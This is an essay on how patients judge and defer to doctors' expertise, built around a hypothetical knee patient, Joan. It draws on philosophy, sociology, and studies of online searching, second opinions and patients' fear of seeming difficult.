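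Joan knows that the surgeon's hospital earns a fee if she has the operation. She should take this into account, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. The rheumatologist may have biases too, such as a preference for the treatments she offers. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for Joan to detect. If most surgeons overrate surgery, asking three more surgeons could make her more confident in the same mistake.

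In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and he rejects the assumption that expert opinion deserves special weight. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that training removes bias. But it doesn't show that experts know no more than novices, since a surgeon who reasons no better than a patient has still seen far more knees.

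Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. A layperson can't check the calculations behind a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether a repair worked. An expert who keeps getting such things right is probably not guessing, especially when there were thousands of possible answers. Goldman adds that once laypeople have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

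Knee operations are harder to judge than air conditioner repairs because knees often get better without treatment. Suppose 80% of the surgeon's patients have less pain a year after the operation. If 75% of similar patients would have improved with exercises alone, the operation helped only about five in every 100. Joan needs to know both figures, but the surgeon's record contains only the first. She also needs to know whether he operates on easier cases than other surgeons.

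### When the expert has something to gain

Goldman calls his conclusions "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Guerrero is less optimistic about what he calls strategic expertise contexts. In these, one person is an expert and the other is not, both know it, and their interests differ enough to give the non-expert some reason for doubt, whether or not the expert is lying. Guerrero's examples include lawyers and clients, mechanics and car owners, and doctors and patients.

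Many philosophers hold that people may normally believe what they are told unless they have a special reason not to. Guerrero argues that this rule doesn't cover strategic expertise contexts, where the listener should first investigate the speaker. He separates four questions that Joan might ask about the surgeon:

- Is he an expert in this field?
- Is he more of an expert than the rheumatologist?
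- Does he sincerely believe what he is telling her?
- Is this particular piece of advice likely to be right?

Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. The surgeon's qualifications show that he is an expert, but they provide very little evidence of his sincerity. A sincere surgeon may still be wrong about this knee. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* discusses Lackey's extreme example of an American gynaecologist who used his real medical expertise to assault thousands of patients.

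Disclosing experts' interests is of limited help. Joan already knows that surgeons earn money from surgery, so an official statement saying so won't tell her how far to discount the advice. Guerrero prefers evidence of an expert's past honesty. Warning signs include faking data, misrepresenting opponents, and repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. He thinks a layperson ideally needs records of both success and honesty, and that both are usually hard to find.

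Sometimes an expert's interests can be brought closer to the layperson's. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed. In a story Guerrero tells, the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers had to be on a plane at midnight, which gave them a strong reason to do the job properly. A similar arrangement would be harder to make for Joan's surgeon. A hospital could link his pay to his patients' results, but he might then refuse to operate on difficult knees.

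Guerrero's main proposal is a public database of experts, run by a neutral body. It would include their credentials, past results and any evidence about their honesty. Courts and journalists could pick experts from it at random, so that nobody could choose only those with a convenient opinion. Guerrero acknowledges that keeping the database accurate and independent would be difficult, but he is right that Joan can't assemble this information alone in the few weeks before her operation.

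### Why better judgement is hard to recognise

Even with good information about both doctors, Joan may favour the one who agrees with her. Brown (2024), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, draws on work by philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and psychologist David Dunning suggesting that novices are not very good at recognising an expert's better judgement when it differs from their own. People who know little about a subject also struggle to judge how much others know about it.

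Suppose Joan judges doctors by how often they agree with her. She answers 60% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, and everyone's errors are independent. On average, she will agree with a doctor who is right 90% of the time on 58 questions out of 100, and with a doctor who is right 70% of the time on 54. She would need to ask a great many questions to tell which doctor is better.

On questions where common sense is misleading, Joan might be right only 40% of the time. She would then agree with the better doctor on 42 questions out of 100 and with the worse one on 46, so her test would favour the worse doctor. Asking more questions would make her more confident in the wrong choice.

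This is a problem for any patient who looks for a doctor who "makes sense". Joan can still use the indirect evidence that Goldman describes, because she doesn't need an opinion about cartilage to find out who paid for a study or how many patients recovered. She can also use her own opinion to decide when to look for more evidence, but she shouldn't use it to judge the doctors' answers.

### The limits of doctors' expertise

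Joan has so far assumed that at least one of her doctors knows the answer. Brown argues that doctors' expertise is narrower than patients tend to think. She accepts that modern medicine has produced many effective treatments, and that doctors can be very reliable at tasks such as diagnosing common conditions and performing routine procedures. But she doubts whether doctors can tell a patient which treatment to choose.

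Treatment choices depend on values as well as facts. Brown's example is early breast cancer, where a woman may be able to choose between having the whole breast removed and having only the lump removed, followed by radiotherapy. Doctors typically consider neither option medically better, so the decision may depend on how much she minds losing the breast or making repeated hospital visits.

Values also affect the evidence. Researchers have to decide which results to measure and how strong the evidence must be before they claim that a treatment works. If a trial of knee surgery measures how far patients can walk, Joan may not learn much from it about whether she will sleep better. A doctor may also be more willing to take risks than the patient, and this may affect the recommendation without either of them noticing.

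Brown argues that medical research tends to overstate benefits and understate harms. Researchers have reasons to look for impressive results, companies have money at stake, and trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. Combining many trials in a review doesn't always solve the problem, because faults in the trials carry over into the review. This matters most when a treatment's benefit is small, since a modest exaggeration could then hide that the treatment does more harm than good.

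Doctors also have to interpret the evidence, and many have trouble with the statistics. Brown cites research in which between 28% and 40% of doctors got at least one of three simple questions wrong, including one on converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000. In other studies, many doctors could not work out how likely it was that a patient with a positive screening test had the disease. Most of the numeracy studies Brown cites are more than ten years old, so they are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how today's doctors would do.

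The way people present the figures makes this worse. A drug that reduces a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 "halves the risk", but it helps only one patient in 1,000. Brown notes that reports often give the relative change for benefits and the absolute change for harms, which makes the benefits look larger by comparison.

Joan may still be better off deferring to her doctor. Brown thinks this is usually true even for a patient who understands all these weaknesses. But the case for letting a doctor's word replace the patient's own reasons is weaker when the evidence is poor or the choice depends on what the patient values.

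### Checking a screening result

Joan can use screening statistics to check the content of a doctor's advice without medical training. Suppose she has a routine screening test for a disease that 1% of women her age have. The test detects 90% of cases, but it also gives a positive result for 9% of women who don't have the disease. She tests positive, and a doctor tells her that she almost certainly has the disease because the test catches nine cases in ten.

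Joan can check this by imagining 1,000 women like her.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Does not have it | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 women who test positive, only 9, or about 9%, have the disease. The doctor has confused the chance of a positive test in someone who is ill with the chance of illness in someone who tests positive. Joan is still much more likely to be healthy than ill, but she is about nine times as likely to have the disease as she was before the test, so she should have a follow-up test.

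Joan can check the arithmetic herself, but not the figures that go into it. If she had symptoms that raised her starting risk to 10%, then 90 of every 171 women like her who tested positive, or 53%, would have the disease. A doctor is more likely to know which starting risk applies, so Joan could ask, "Out of 100 women like me who get this result, how many turn out to have the disease?" If the doctor can't answer, Joan should get the figure elsewhere, but this doesn't tell her much about how well the same doctor treats the disease.

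### Deferring without giving up autonomy

Brown gives three reasons for thinking that patients can depend on experts and still be autonomous, meaning that they direct their own lives according to their own values. If Brown is right, Joan's decision can really be hers even if she depends on doctors for most of what she knows about her knee.

People need accurate beliefs to act on their values. A man who has a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile has not made an autonomous choice, even if no one pressured him. He does not need to know how the body produces sperm. If a doctor tells him that he will be infertile and he believes it, relying on the doctor has made his choice more autonomous.

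Autonomy also doesn't require people to decide everything alone. Brown points out that relatives often help patients work out what they care about and explain it to doctors. Joan's sister might remind her how miserable she was the last time she couldn't walk the dog, and the decision would still be Joan's own.

Brown follows the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker in treating what a doctor says as evidence, much as Worsnip does. Joan therefore stays in control of what she believes as long as she can judge her sources and change her mind about them.

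Brown's argument depends on Joan having a realistic view of her doctors. If she overestimates their expertise, she gives their advice too much weight on a matter central to her decision. Even if she judges them correctly, she may have little practical choice. She can refuse the operation, but she may struggle to get a treatment her doctors don't support. Autonomy therefore depends partly on what hospitals offer.

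### Does doing your own research help?

People who distrust an expert are often told to do their own research, which usually means searching online. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed Americans recent news articles and encouraged some participants to search online before judging whether the articles were true. In all of the first four studies, searching made people more likely to believe articles that professional fact-checkers rated false.

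| Study | When people judged the articles | Comparison | Increase in the chance of rating a false article as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | Searchers and a separate group | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | Within 48 hours of publication | Same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 3 to 6 months after publication | Same people before and after searching | 6.6 points |
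| 4 | Within 72 hours, COVID-19 articles only | Same people before and after searching | 6.7 points |

In the second study, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to false. Some people might have changed their answer without searching, but that can't explain the first study's results, because each person in that study judged an article only once.

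A fifth study recorded what people found on Google, and the increase was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search finds little reliable information. Unreliable sites often copy each other's stories and use distinctive phrases, so someone who searches for one of those phrases finds several sites that appear to confirm the story. Their agreement is like that of the colleague who backs the surgeon whether he is right or wrong. The fifth study can't fully establish this explanation, because people who got worse results may also have differed in other ways.

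Searching doesn't always have this effect. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* measured how credible 104 people found misleading videos before and after they searched online. The average credibility rating for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The ratings were already low before the search, so these people may have been looking for reasons to reject the videos. The study is also much smaller than those by Aslett and colleagues.

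People's existing beliefs can affect what they find when they search for information. Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies of this effect in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?*, Urminsky gives the example of someone who thinks caffeine is healthy and wants to know more about its effects. This person may unintentionally build that belief into the question, and the search engine then returns results that fit it. Joan could do the same by searching for "benefits of knee surgery" after seeing the surgeon, or "unnecessary knee surgery" after seeing the rheumatologist.

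When Leung and Urminsky prompted people to correct for the effect of narrow searches on their beliefs, the prompt helped only a little. People updated their beliefs more when the researchers changed the search tool to return broader results. So Joan probably shouldn't rely on her own efforts to search with an open mind. She would do better to start with a source that compares surgery with exercise directly, such as a decision aid, which sets out a patient's options and their likely outcomes.

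These experiments don't show that reading about a torn cartilage would mislead Joan. Aslett and colleagues studied news stories, many of them only hours old, whereas doctors have studied common operations for years. The danger is probably greater with a new or obscure treatment. If a clinic invents a name for its injection, a search for that name may find little except the clinic's advertising and sites that repeat it.

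Reading can be useful even if it doesn't help Joan pick the right treatment. Brown cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who thinks doing your own research can improve your understanding but doubts that regularly relying on it leads to more true beliefs. Joan could read about her knee before she next sees the surgeon, then ask him why he expects the operation to work better than the exercises.

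## Why do patients defer to doctors in the consulting room and check them outside it?

Joan goes back to the surgeon intending to ask why he expects the operation to work better than exercises. He asks where the knee hurts, bends her leg, tells her he would still operate and offers her a date for the operation. She says the date would be fine. That evening she spends two hours reading about torn cartilage, and she doesn't tell him about it.

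Many patients expect to keep quiet when they disagree with a doctor. Adams, Elwyn and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, asked 1,340 patients over 40 to imagine choosing a treatment for heart disease. About 93% said they would ask the doctor questions and 94% would discuss their preferences, but only 14% would speak up if they disagreed with the recommendation. Although 79% felt confident they could disagree, only 14% thought that doing so was socially acceptable, and only 15% expected it to lead to a good outcome.

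The 14% figure probably overstates how many patients would stay silent. Adams and colleagues used a seven-point scale and counted an average of five or more as a yes, so the other 86% include undecided people. However, they applied the same rule to asking questions, and nearly everyone met it. Patients seem to see asking a doctor a question as quite different from telling one they disagree.

### Where a doctor's authority comes from

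The American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave the classic explanation of why patients defer to doctors in *The Social System* (1951). He described sickness as a social role with its own rights and duties. Other people excuse a sick person from work and don't blame her for being ill. In return, she must try to get better, which includes finding a competent doctor and cooperating with treatment. On this view, as Haug explains in *The Erosion of Professional Authority* (1976), the gap in competence between doctor and patient justifies the doctor's greater power, and the patient owes the doctor trust and obedience.

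Parsons's theory can explain why Joan goes along with the surgeon, since a patient who argues may seem not to be trying to get better. It explains her evening of reading less well. It also fits a broken leg better than an illness that lasts for decades, such as diabetes, where the patient has to manage most of the treatment herself.

Eliot Freidson argued in 1970 that doctors' authority depends on power as well as knowledge. Doctors have won the right to control their own work, and they largely decide who gets a prescription, a scan or a hospital bed. Joan can't book an operating theatre herself, however much she reads. Haug adds that professionals can use an organisation's rules to enforce a decision, whether or not the client thinks it is good for her.

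Freidson also expected doctors and patients to disagree, because they see illness from different points of view, and he regarded treatment as a kind of negotiation. Patients do much of their part outside the consulting room, where they discuss their illness with relatives, friends and neighbours. Freidson called these people the "lay referral system". Joan's includes her sister and the neighbour who recovered by doing exercises. People checked their doctors' advice this way long before they could search online.

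Haug thought doctors were losing authority because they were losing their monopoly on medical knowledge. More Americans had finished school, the media and self-help books explained diseases, and nurses and assistants had taken over some of doctors' work. To see whether the same thing was happening elsewhere, she interviewed 47 people in Britain and 22 in the Soviet Union in 1974, including 26 doctors.

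Doctors in both countries told Haug that educated patients were harder to treat because they wanted explanations and argued. When she asked staff at one Soviet clinic what would happen once everyone had a university education, the head of the clinic laughed and said that all patients would then be neurotic. The state expected Soviet doctors to teach patients about health, but the doctors still preferred patients to accept advice without question. Some told Haug that their leaflets described treatments but gave little detail about symptoms, so that readers wouldn't turn up with imaginary illnesses.

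Haug also found that doctors in both countries controlled access to benefits other than treatment, which helped them keep their authority. For example, a patient who needs a sick note to be excused from work has a reason to stay on good terms with the doctor, whatever she thinks of the advice.

Her evidence comes mainly from doctors, whom she did not choose at random and who may remember argumentative patients better than quiet ones. But she usefully points out that patients who follow a treatment aren't necessarily deferring to their doctor. They may follow it because they talked the doctor into prescribing what they wanted.

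Better access to medical knowledge may not be the only cause of the decline, because some patients wanted more guidance than their doctors offered. *I Want to Worry About It*, a 2026 conference paper based on 60 interviews and a survey of 2,084 American adults, describes patients who wanted specific advice on supplements, diets and exercise. Many were disappointed when their doctors gave none, and they turned to alternative practitioners or rejected vaccines.

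In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens explained why meeting an expert in person matters. People depend on systems they can't inspect, such as medicine and air travel. Giddens called these "expert systems", and he called the places where people meet their representatives "access points". A doctor who seems calm and competent renews a patient's trust in medicine as a whole, and a careless one can damage it. If Giddens is right, Joan responds partly to the surgeon's manner in the consulting room. At home she has only his advice, and she may find it less convincing. This could be an improvement, since his manner is poor evidence of whether trimming cartilage works.

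The same patient may also be both obedient and sceptical. Deborah Lupton interviewed 60 people in Sydney for *Consumerism, Reflexivity and the Medical Encounter* (1997). At the time, some writers thought patients were becoming consumers, who question advice and go elsewhere if they don't like it. Lupton found that the same people could act as consumers or as passive patients, depending on the situation, and could even want to be both at once. She argued that the idea of the rational consumer leaves out emotion. Someone who compares surgeons carefully may still want a doctor to take charge when she is in pain.

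### How the conversation limits disagreement

Recordings of consultations suggest that patients can defer without anyone pressuring them. *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners* (Lian, Nettleton and Wifstad, 2021) analysed ten English consultations closely and compared them with about 200 others. All ten began with the doctor asking questions, sometimes as many as 25, for up to nine minutes. Most needed only a yes, a no or a few words in reply.

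One 70-year-old woman answered 21 questions about her symptoms and didn't ask about her recent blood tests until nearly 11 minutes into the appointment, when less than a minute was left. Lian and colleagues argue that the person who asks the questions controls the topic, so patients get little chance to raise their own concerns. The doctor needs most of the answers, but a patient who politely gives them may run out of time before she can mention her doubts.

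Some of the doctors did create such a moment. One asked, "In your mind what do you think we should do next?" If the surgeon asked Joan this, she could mention the exercises without interrupting or contradicting him. The doctors had volunteered and knew they were being recorded, so patients may get fewer such openings in other consultations.

Doctors also give patients some of what they need to check a diagnosis. Anssi Peräkylä studied recordings from Finnish general practice in *Authority and Accountability* (1998). He found that doctors often pointed to the evidence for a diagnosis, particularly when the patient might not see how the examination had led to it. Peräkylä concluded that doctors claim authority but also treat themselves as accountable for their conclusions. If the surgeon tells Joan that he blames the tear because her knee hurt when he twisted it, she can accept this in the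 room and find out later how reliable the twisting test is.

When patients resist a recommendation, doctors usually try harder to persuade them. In *Medical Authority under Siege* (2020), Tanya Stivers and Stefan Timmermans analysed 39 recorded visits in which parents resisted a treatment that a doctor had recommended for a child with epilepsy. Some parents preferred something else, some were afraid of the treatment, and some had seen how an earlier treatment affected their child. The doctors rarely gave in outright. They tended to pressure parents who had a preference, coax those who were afraid, and accommodate those who spoke from experience. They gave the most ground to this last group because a parent knows better than a doctor what happened at home.

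In *On the Remarkable Persistence of Asymmetry in Doctor/Patient Interaction* (2011), Alison Pilnick and Robert Dingwall asked why this imbalance had survived decades of effort to make medicine more patient-centred. They argued that some inequality is part of a doctor's role and that better training could not remove it entirely, because people go to doctors for knowledge and authority they don't have themselves.

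This explains well why Joan lets the surgeon run the examination. It explains her silence less well, because the surgeon could know far more about knees than she does and still hear her doubts. A difference in knowledge also can't explain why most of the patients in the heart disease survey felt able to disagree but would not.

### The fear of being a difficult patient

Patients often say they defer because they worry about what might happen to them afterwards. *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult' among key obstacles* (Frosch, May and colleagues, 2012) reports on six focus groups with 48 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The participants said they wanted to share decisions with their doctors. But even relatively affluent and well-educated people felt they had to defer during appointments, because some doctors were authoritarian and because they feared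 their doctors would think them difficult.

According to the health blog Health Populi, these patients felt dependent on their doctors' goodwill because they might need to come back. Softness (2012), in *Patients fear "rocking the boat" in doctors' visits*, adds that many felt like scolded children and worried that even a question would seem like a challenge. Joan may have a similar reason to be agreeable now, since she will need the surgeon to see her again quickly if the operation goes badly.

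The heart disease survey gives some idea of how common these fears are, which six focus groups can't show. Among the patients who would not disagree with their doctor, 47% feared being seen as difficult, 40% thought disagreeing would damage the relationship, and 52% worried that it might stop them getting the care they wanted. Age, race, education and income did not predict who would speak up. Patients who preferred to make their own medical decisions were twice as likely as others to say they would.

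Staff have confirmed that patients have some reason to worry about being seen as difficult. Hrisos and Thomson (2013), in *Seeing It from Both Sides*, interviewed 16 patients, four relatives and 39 staff from two hospitals in north-east England. Patients worried about seeming rude or pushy. Few thought staff would deliberately harm them, but they feared a nurse might answer the bell more slowly or show them less sympathy. Staff said colleagues did label some patients as awkward. Some staff suspected that anyone who asked a lot of questions or wrote things down was preparing to complain.

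These suspicions can make care less safe. Hrisos and Thomson found that some staff avoided inquisitive patients or told them less, so as to face fewer questions. Patients avoided staff who seemed unfriendly. A 70-year-old woman said that if she didn't know what was in her drip, she would wait to ask "the nice one". Another patient hid an incident from her husband because he would have raised it with the staff, and she was the one in their care.

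A patient's silence can also mislead doctors. A surgical registrar told Hrisos and Thomson that people often assume a patient who asks no questions has none. If Joan says nothing because she is afraid of annoying the surgeon, he may reasonably conclude she is happy with the plan. He then has no reason to explain it further, and she goes home with the same doubts.

Even people who work in hospitals hold back questions when a relative is the patient. One senior member of staff admitted doing so in case the family got a reputation for making trouble. This person knew how hospitals work and could presumably have asked a good question, so ignorance can't have been the main obstacle.

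### Asking patients to watch for errors

Hand washing is a good test of whether patients stay silent because they know less than staff, because no one needs medical training to notice that a nurse has gone from one bed to the next without washing their hands. The lapse is also common. Buregyeya, Atusingwize and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholders' perceptions towards patients' participation in promoting hand hygiene among health care*, report that staff caring for critically ill patients follow good practice only about 9% of the time in low-income countries, and rarely more than 70% of the time in high-income ones. A reminder takes a few seconds and could prevent a serious infection, so by the earlier reasoning about when a check is worth making, patients should be reminding staff constantly.

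Most of the patients Hrisos and Thomson interviewed said they probably or definitely wouldn't ask staff about washing their hands. A 67-year-old man thought asking would insult the staff's professionalism. Others said they shouldn't have to ask, because washing hands is part of the job. Some would ask if they had seen someone skip it, and one woman said she would feel comfortable asking only after she had caught a bad infection.

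*A 5‐facet framework to describe patient engagement in patient safety* (Duhn and Medves, 2018) cites an American survey of 2,078 discharged patients in which 91% agreed that patients can help prevent errors. But patients prefer asking for facts to challenging someone's behaviour. Asking "What is this tablet for?" can reveal a mistake without accusing anyone, while "Have you washed your hands?" sounds like an accusation.

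Hospital staff make a similar distinction. In *Making infection prevention and control everyone's business*, Sutton, Brewster and Tarrant (2019) interviewed 39 staff from two English hospital trusts. The staff liked giving patients wipes for their own hands but were less keen on patients monitoring staff. One nurse said it was embarrassing when a patient caught you out. An executive worried that encouraging patients to question staff would undo the trust hospitals try to build. Others thought it unfair to expect people in pain, or their frightened relatives, to supervise professionals.

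The fairness objection is strong. If a hospital relies on patients to catch errors, those too ill or too shy to speak will get the least protection. This is a reason not to make patients responsible for safety, but it doesn't show that a patient who wants to ask should keep quiet. Sutton and colleagues also cite studies in which staff washed their hands more often when patients observed them.

In Uganda, Buregyeya and colleagues held seven focus groups with patients and interviewed 23 health workers. Most patients and most health workers disliked the idea of patients giving reminders. One health worker compared it to a child telling his father to wash his hands before a meal, which offends the father even though the child may be right. Patients feared rude replies or worse treatment, and one focus group mentioned a wrong dose of medicine.

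Some health workers at a private hospital thought hygiene reminders from patients would be more acceptable there because patients paid for their care, the hospital needed to keep them, and a complaint to the managers would cause a worker more trouble than the brief embarrassment of being reminded. These patients knew no more about hygiene than patients at a public clinic, but they had more power. This supports Freidson's view that deference depends on power as well as knowledge. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes mostly from staff at one non-profit hospital talking about what would happen, and one of them said he had never seen a patient give a reminder.

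None of these studies measured whether vigilance damages trust, but the interviews show that patients and staff expect it to, and that this is enough to make them avoid each other. Yet patients can become more watchful without losing trust altogether. Duhn and Medves interviewed 30 patients at a small Canadian hospital, 11 of whom described errors in their own or a relative's care. One woman said she had once treated a doctor's word as absolute. She now asked questions and wrote down the answers, but said distrust of her doctors was not the main reason.

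Checking can easily cause offence. Her notebook was an ordinary precaution to her, but some of the English staff would have taken it as the start of a complaint. Telling staff the reason might help, for example by saying "I forget things, so I'm writing this down." Duhn and Medves also report that patients are more willing to check when staff encourage them. If a nurse says "Please remind me if I forget to wash my hands", the reminder is much less likely to seem like an insult.

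An error can also make a patient too cautious. A man in the same Canadian study avoided medicines he needed because a medication error had harmed his mother. He had good evidence that doctors make mistakes, but he responded by rejecting advice that was probably right.

### Checking at home

Patients can avoid most of these problems by checking after they leave, when they have more time and don't risk offending the doctor. Health Populi reports that some of the Californian patients said they felt short of time during appointments and knew the doctor did too. They searched online before and after their visits, partly because they couldn't take in everything the doctor said. Other patients get a second opinion, and a growing number ask a chatbot.

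People who search after an appointment don't necessarily distrust their doctor. *A mixed methods systematic review of the effects of patient online self-diagnosing* (Farnood, Johnston and Mair, 2020) covers 25 studies, including a survey in which 57.5% of participants gave their doctor a perfect score for trust but still searched online after the visit. The participants were members of online support forums, who probably search more than most patients. Some may only have wanted to understand the doctor's advice, or to find out how other people had coped, rather than to test the advice.

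In a study of patients with multiple sclerosis, 20% went online because they didn't trust their doctor's diagnosis or advice. But most of the evidence that Farnood and colleagues collected suggests that patients use the internet as well as seeing their doctor, and value the doctor's opinion more. They read to learn medical vocabulary and prepare questions.

Patients often don't tell their doctors what they have looked up. In an Israeli survey, 81% never showed their doctors what they had found. Some were embarrassed or short of time, and others didn't want to seem to be telling the doctor how to do the job. One patient recalled that after hearing about a search, the doctor leaned back, sighed and seemed to stop listening. But in another study, 82% of people who used online support groups were satisfied with how their doctors reacted to hearing about it. That figure may be high because people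 who expected a bad reaction hadn't told their doctors.

When patients do mention what they have read, they often want the doctor to check it. In *Cancer-Related Internet Use and Its Association With Patient Decision Making and Trust*, George, Iwuanyanwu and colleagues (2019) surveyed patients at an American clinic that runs early trials of cancer drugs. They asked the 179 who used the internet for cancer-related purposes how they verified what they found. Of those who answered, 71% said they asked their doctor, 22% believed a claim if they saw it in several places, and 9% didn't verify it at all. Almost all (97%) trusted their doctor's advice over the internet.

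These patients mainly use the doctor to check what they read online, rather than the reverse. That is sensible when a website promises a miracle cure, because an oncologist will know much more about it than the patient. It works less well if the website gives a good reason to doubt the oncologist's own recommendation. If Joan reads that exercises often work as well as surgery and asks only her surgeon whether this is true, his answer isn't independent of the advice she is trying to test. She could also ask the rheumatologist, or ask the surgeon which trials he relies on and look for a summary of them.

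Fewer patients may ask their doctors than the 71% suggests. Only 52% of those who answered a separate question said they had discussed internet information with their doctor or planned to. The rest most often said they trusted the doctor to make the best choice. The clinic's patients had advanced cancer and were seeking or receiving experimental treatment from specialists, so George and colleagues may have found more trust than they would have among people with less serious conditions, such as sore knees.

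### Reading the doctor's notes

A patient can also check what the doctor has written about her. This used to be difficult. The British and Soviet doctors whom Haug interviewed disagreed about many things but firmly agreed that patients shouldn't see their own medical records. OpenNotes, a movement that began in the United States, encourages doctors to show patients the notes from each visit.

In *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (2012), Tom Delbanco and colleagues worked with 105 primary care doctors to test whether reading the notes would confuse or worry patients, as doctors had feared. After a year, 99% of the patients who answered a survey wanted to keep seeing their notes, and only a small minority said the notes had worried, confused or offended them. People who disliked the notes may have been less likely to answer, but the survey gives no evidence that being able to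 check doctors turns patients against them.

Some patients who read their notes find what look like mistakes. Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health systems for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (2020). Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those thought it was serious. Common mistakes involved diagnoses, medical history and medicines. Some patients also reported notes about the wrong side of the body or about someone else.

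The patients decided what counted as a mistake, and some may have misread a correct note. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Even if half of the reported mistakes were misunderstandings, about one reader in ten would still have found a real one.

This kind of check suits patients because it relies on what they know best, their own symptoms and medicines. At home, Joan can compare the note with what she remembers and report any discrepancy as a correction to the record. This is easier than telling the surgeon to his face that he is wrong, and he has good reason to welcome the correction.

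### Which deference do patients choose?

Joan behaves the same way in the consulting room whether she chooses to defer because she trusts the surgeon's judgement or feels forced to because she depends on him and is afraid to question it. To find out which patients get the role they want in treatment decisions, researchers often use the Control Preferences Scale, which the nursing researcher Lesley Degner developed with colleagues. In the original version, a patient compares five cards and puts them in order of preference.

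| Role | Who decides on the treatment |
|---|---|
| Active | The patient decides |
| Active-shared | The patient decides after seriously considering the doctor's opinion |
| Collaborative | The patient and doctor share the decision |
| Passive-shared | The doctor decides after seriously considering the patient's opinion |
| Passive | The doctor decides |

Jasvinder Singh and colleagues (2010) combined six studies that asked a total of 3,491 people with cancer which role they wanted and which they had. They grouped the five roles into active, collaborative and passive. A passive role was wanted by 25% of patients but reported by 36%, while 49% wanted to collaborate and only 34% reported doing so. So at least 11% of patients reported a passive role they hadn't wanted. The true figure could be higher, because some patients who wanted a passive role may have had a different one.

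The scale measures who makes the final decision, which limits its use here in two ways. First, it doesn't show whether a patient who lets the doctor decide has really chosen to defer. She may have investigated his record and concluded that he is the better judge, or she may never have thought she was allowed an opinion, and she would pick the last card in either case. Second, it can miss deference by a patient who keeps the final decision. Joan practises self-imposed deference, so she would probably pick the second card, even if she followed the surgeon's advice every time.

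The other limitation is that people disagree about what sharing a decision involves. In the heart disease survey, almost 70% of patients wanted to contribute as much to the decision as their doctor, but only 14% of the whole sample would have voiced disagreement. Patients who would not voice disagreement can still influence the decision by describing their preferences, which nearly all of them were willing to do. But they depend on the doctor to notice that a preference conflicts with the recommendation. If Joan says she hates hospitals and the surgeon simply reassures her, she may not be willing to say more.

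A better test is whether a patient would still defer if disagreeing had no bad consequences for her. By this test, much of patients' silence is probably imposed. About 86% of the patients in the survey would not have voiced disagreement, and 52% of those feared that doing so might interfere with their care. That is about 44% of everyone surveyed, and it is an upper limit on the share who would have stayed silent only because of that fear, since some of them might have deferred anyway. It leaves out people who would have stayed silent for other unwelcome reasons, such as not wanting to seem difficult.

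The test is harder to apply when a patient has grown up believing that she ought to defer. In *Shared decision-making in Cervical Cancer Care at Tikur Anbessa Specialized Hospital*, an Ethiopian oncologist describes a patient who was offended when her doctor offered her a choice between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. She thought a doctor who couldn't say which was best must be incompetent. No one had threatened her care, and she would probably have deferred even if disagreeing had carried no risk. But another patient at the hospital said that people there grow up thinking doctors know better than they do what is good for them, and someone raised that way may never have considered not deferring.

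Doctors can ask each patient how she would like to make the decision, and tell her that she can change her mind. Insisting that every patient decide for herself wouldn't settle this, since it would impose a different role on people who really do want to defer. Joan can make her position clearer by putting her objection as a preference and a question: "I'd rather avoid an operation if exercises would work as well. What makes you think they won't?" The surgeon is more likely to hear this as a request for his expertise than as a challenge to it, and she will learn whether he has an answer.

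## What does a second medical opinion catch?

Joan asks the surgeon why he expects the operation to work better than exercises, and he says that tears like hers rarely settle on their own. She can't tell whether this is a good answer, so she thinks about asking another surgeon. A second opinion lets a patient test the content of a doctor's advice without medical training.

### Who asks for one, and why

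In *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies, one of which found that 44.3% of patients who disagreed with a diagnosis sought a second opinion. That is much higher than the 14% who said they would voice disagreement in the heart disease survey, but the two groups answered very different questions.

Greenfield and colleagues found that women, middle-aged people and those with more education, higher incomes or chronic conditions were more likely to seek second opinions. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications on cancer patients and found much the same, except that younger patients sought second opinions more often. The share of cancer patients who sought a second opinion ranged from 6.5% in a survey of 1,892 people to 42% in a survey of 191 people with gynaecological cancers.

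Most patients sought a second opinion without accusing their first doctor of a mistake. In the surveys Jahanzeb collected, between 49% and 81% wanted confirmation or reassurance, while between 10% and 24% mentioned a poor relationship with the first doctor or a lack of trust. Patients in other fields were sometimes more doubtful. Greenfield and colleagues report that 38% to 40% of orthopaedic patients questioned the first diagnosis or thought it was wrong. At one eye hospital, 41% came because their first doctor had told them that no treatment was possible or that the outlook was poor. Asking again after such news is understandable, but a patient who keeps asking until a doctor gives her the answer she hoped for is no longer checking the first doctor's advice.

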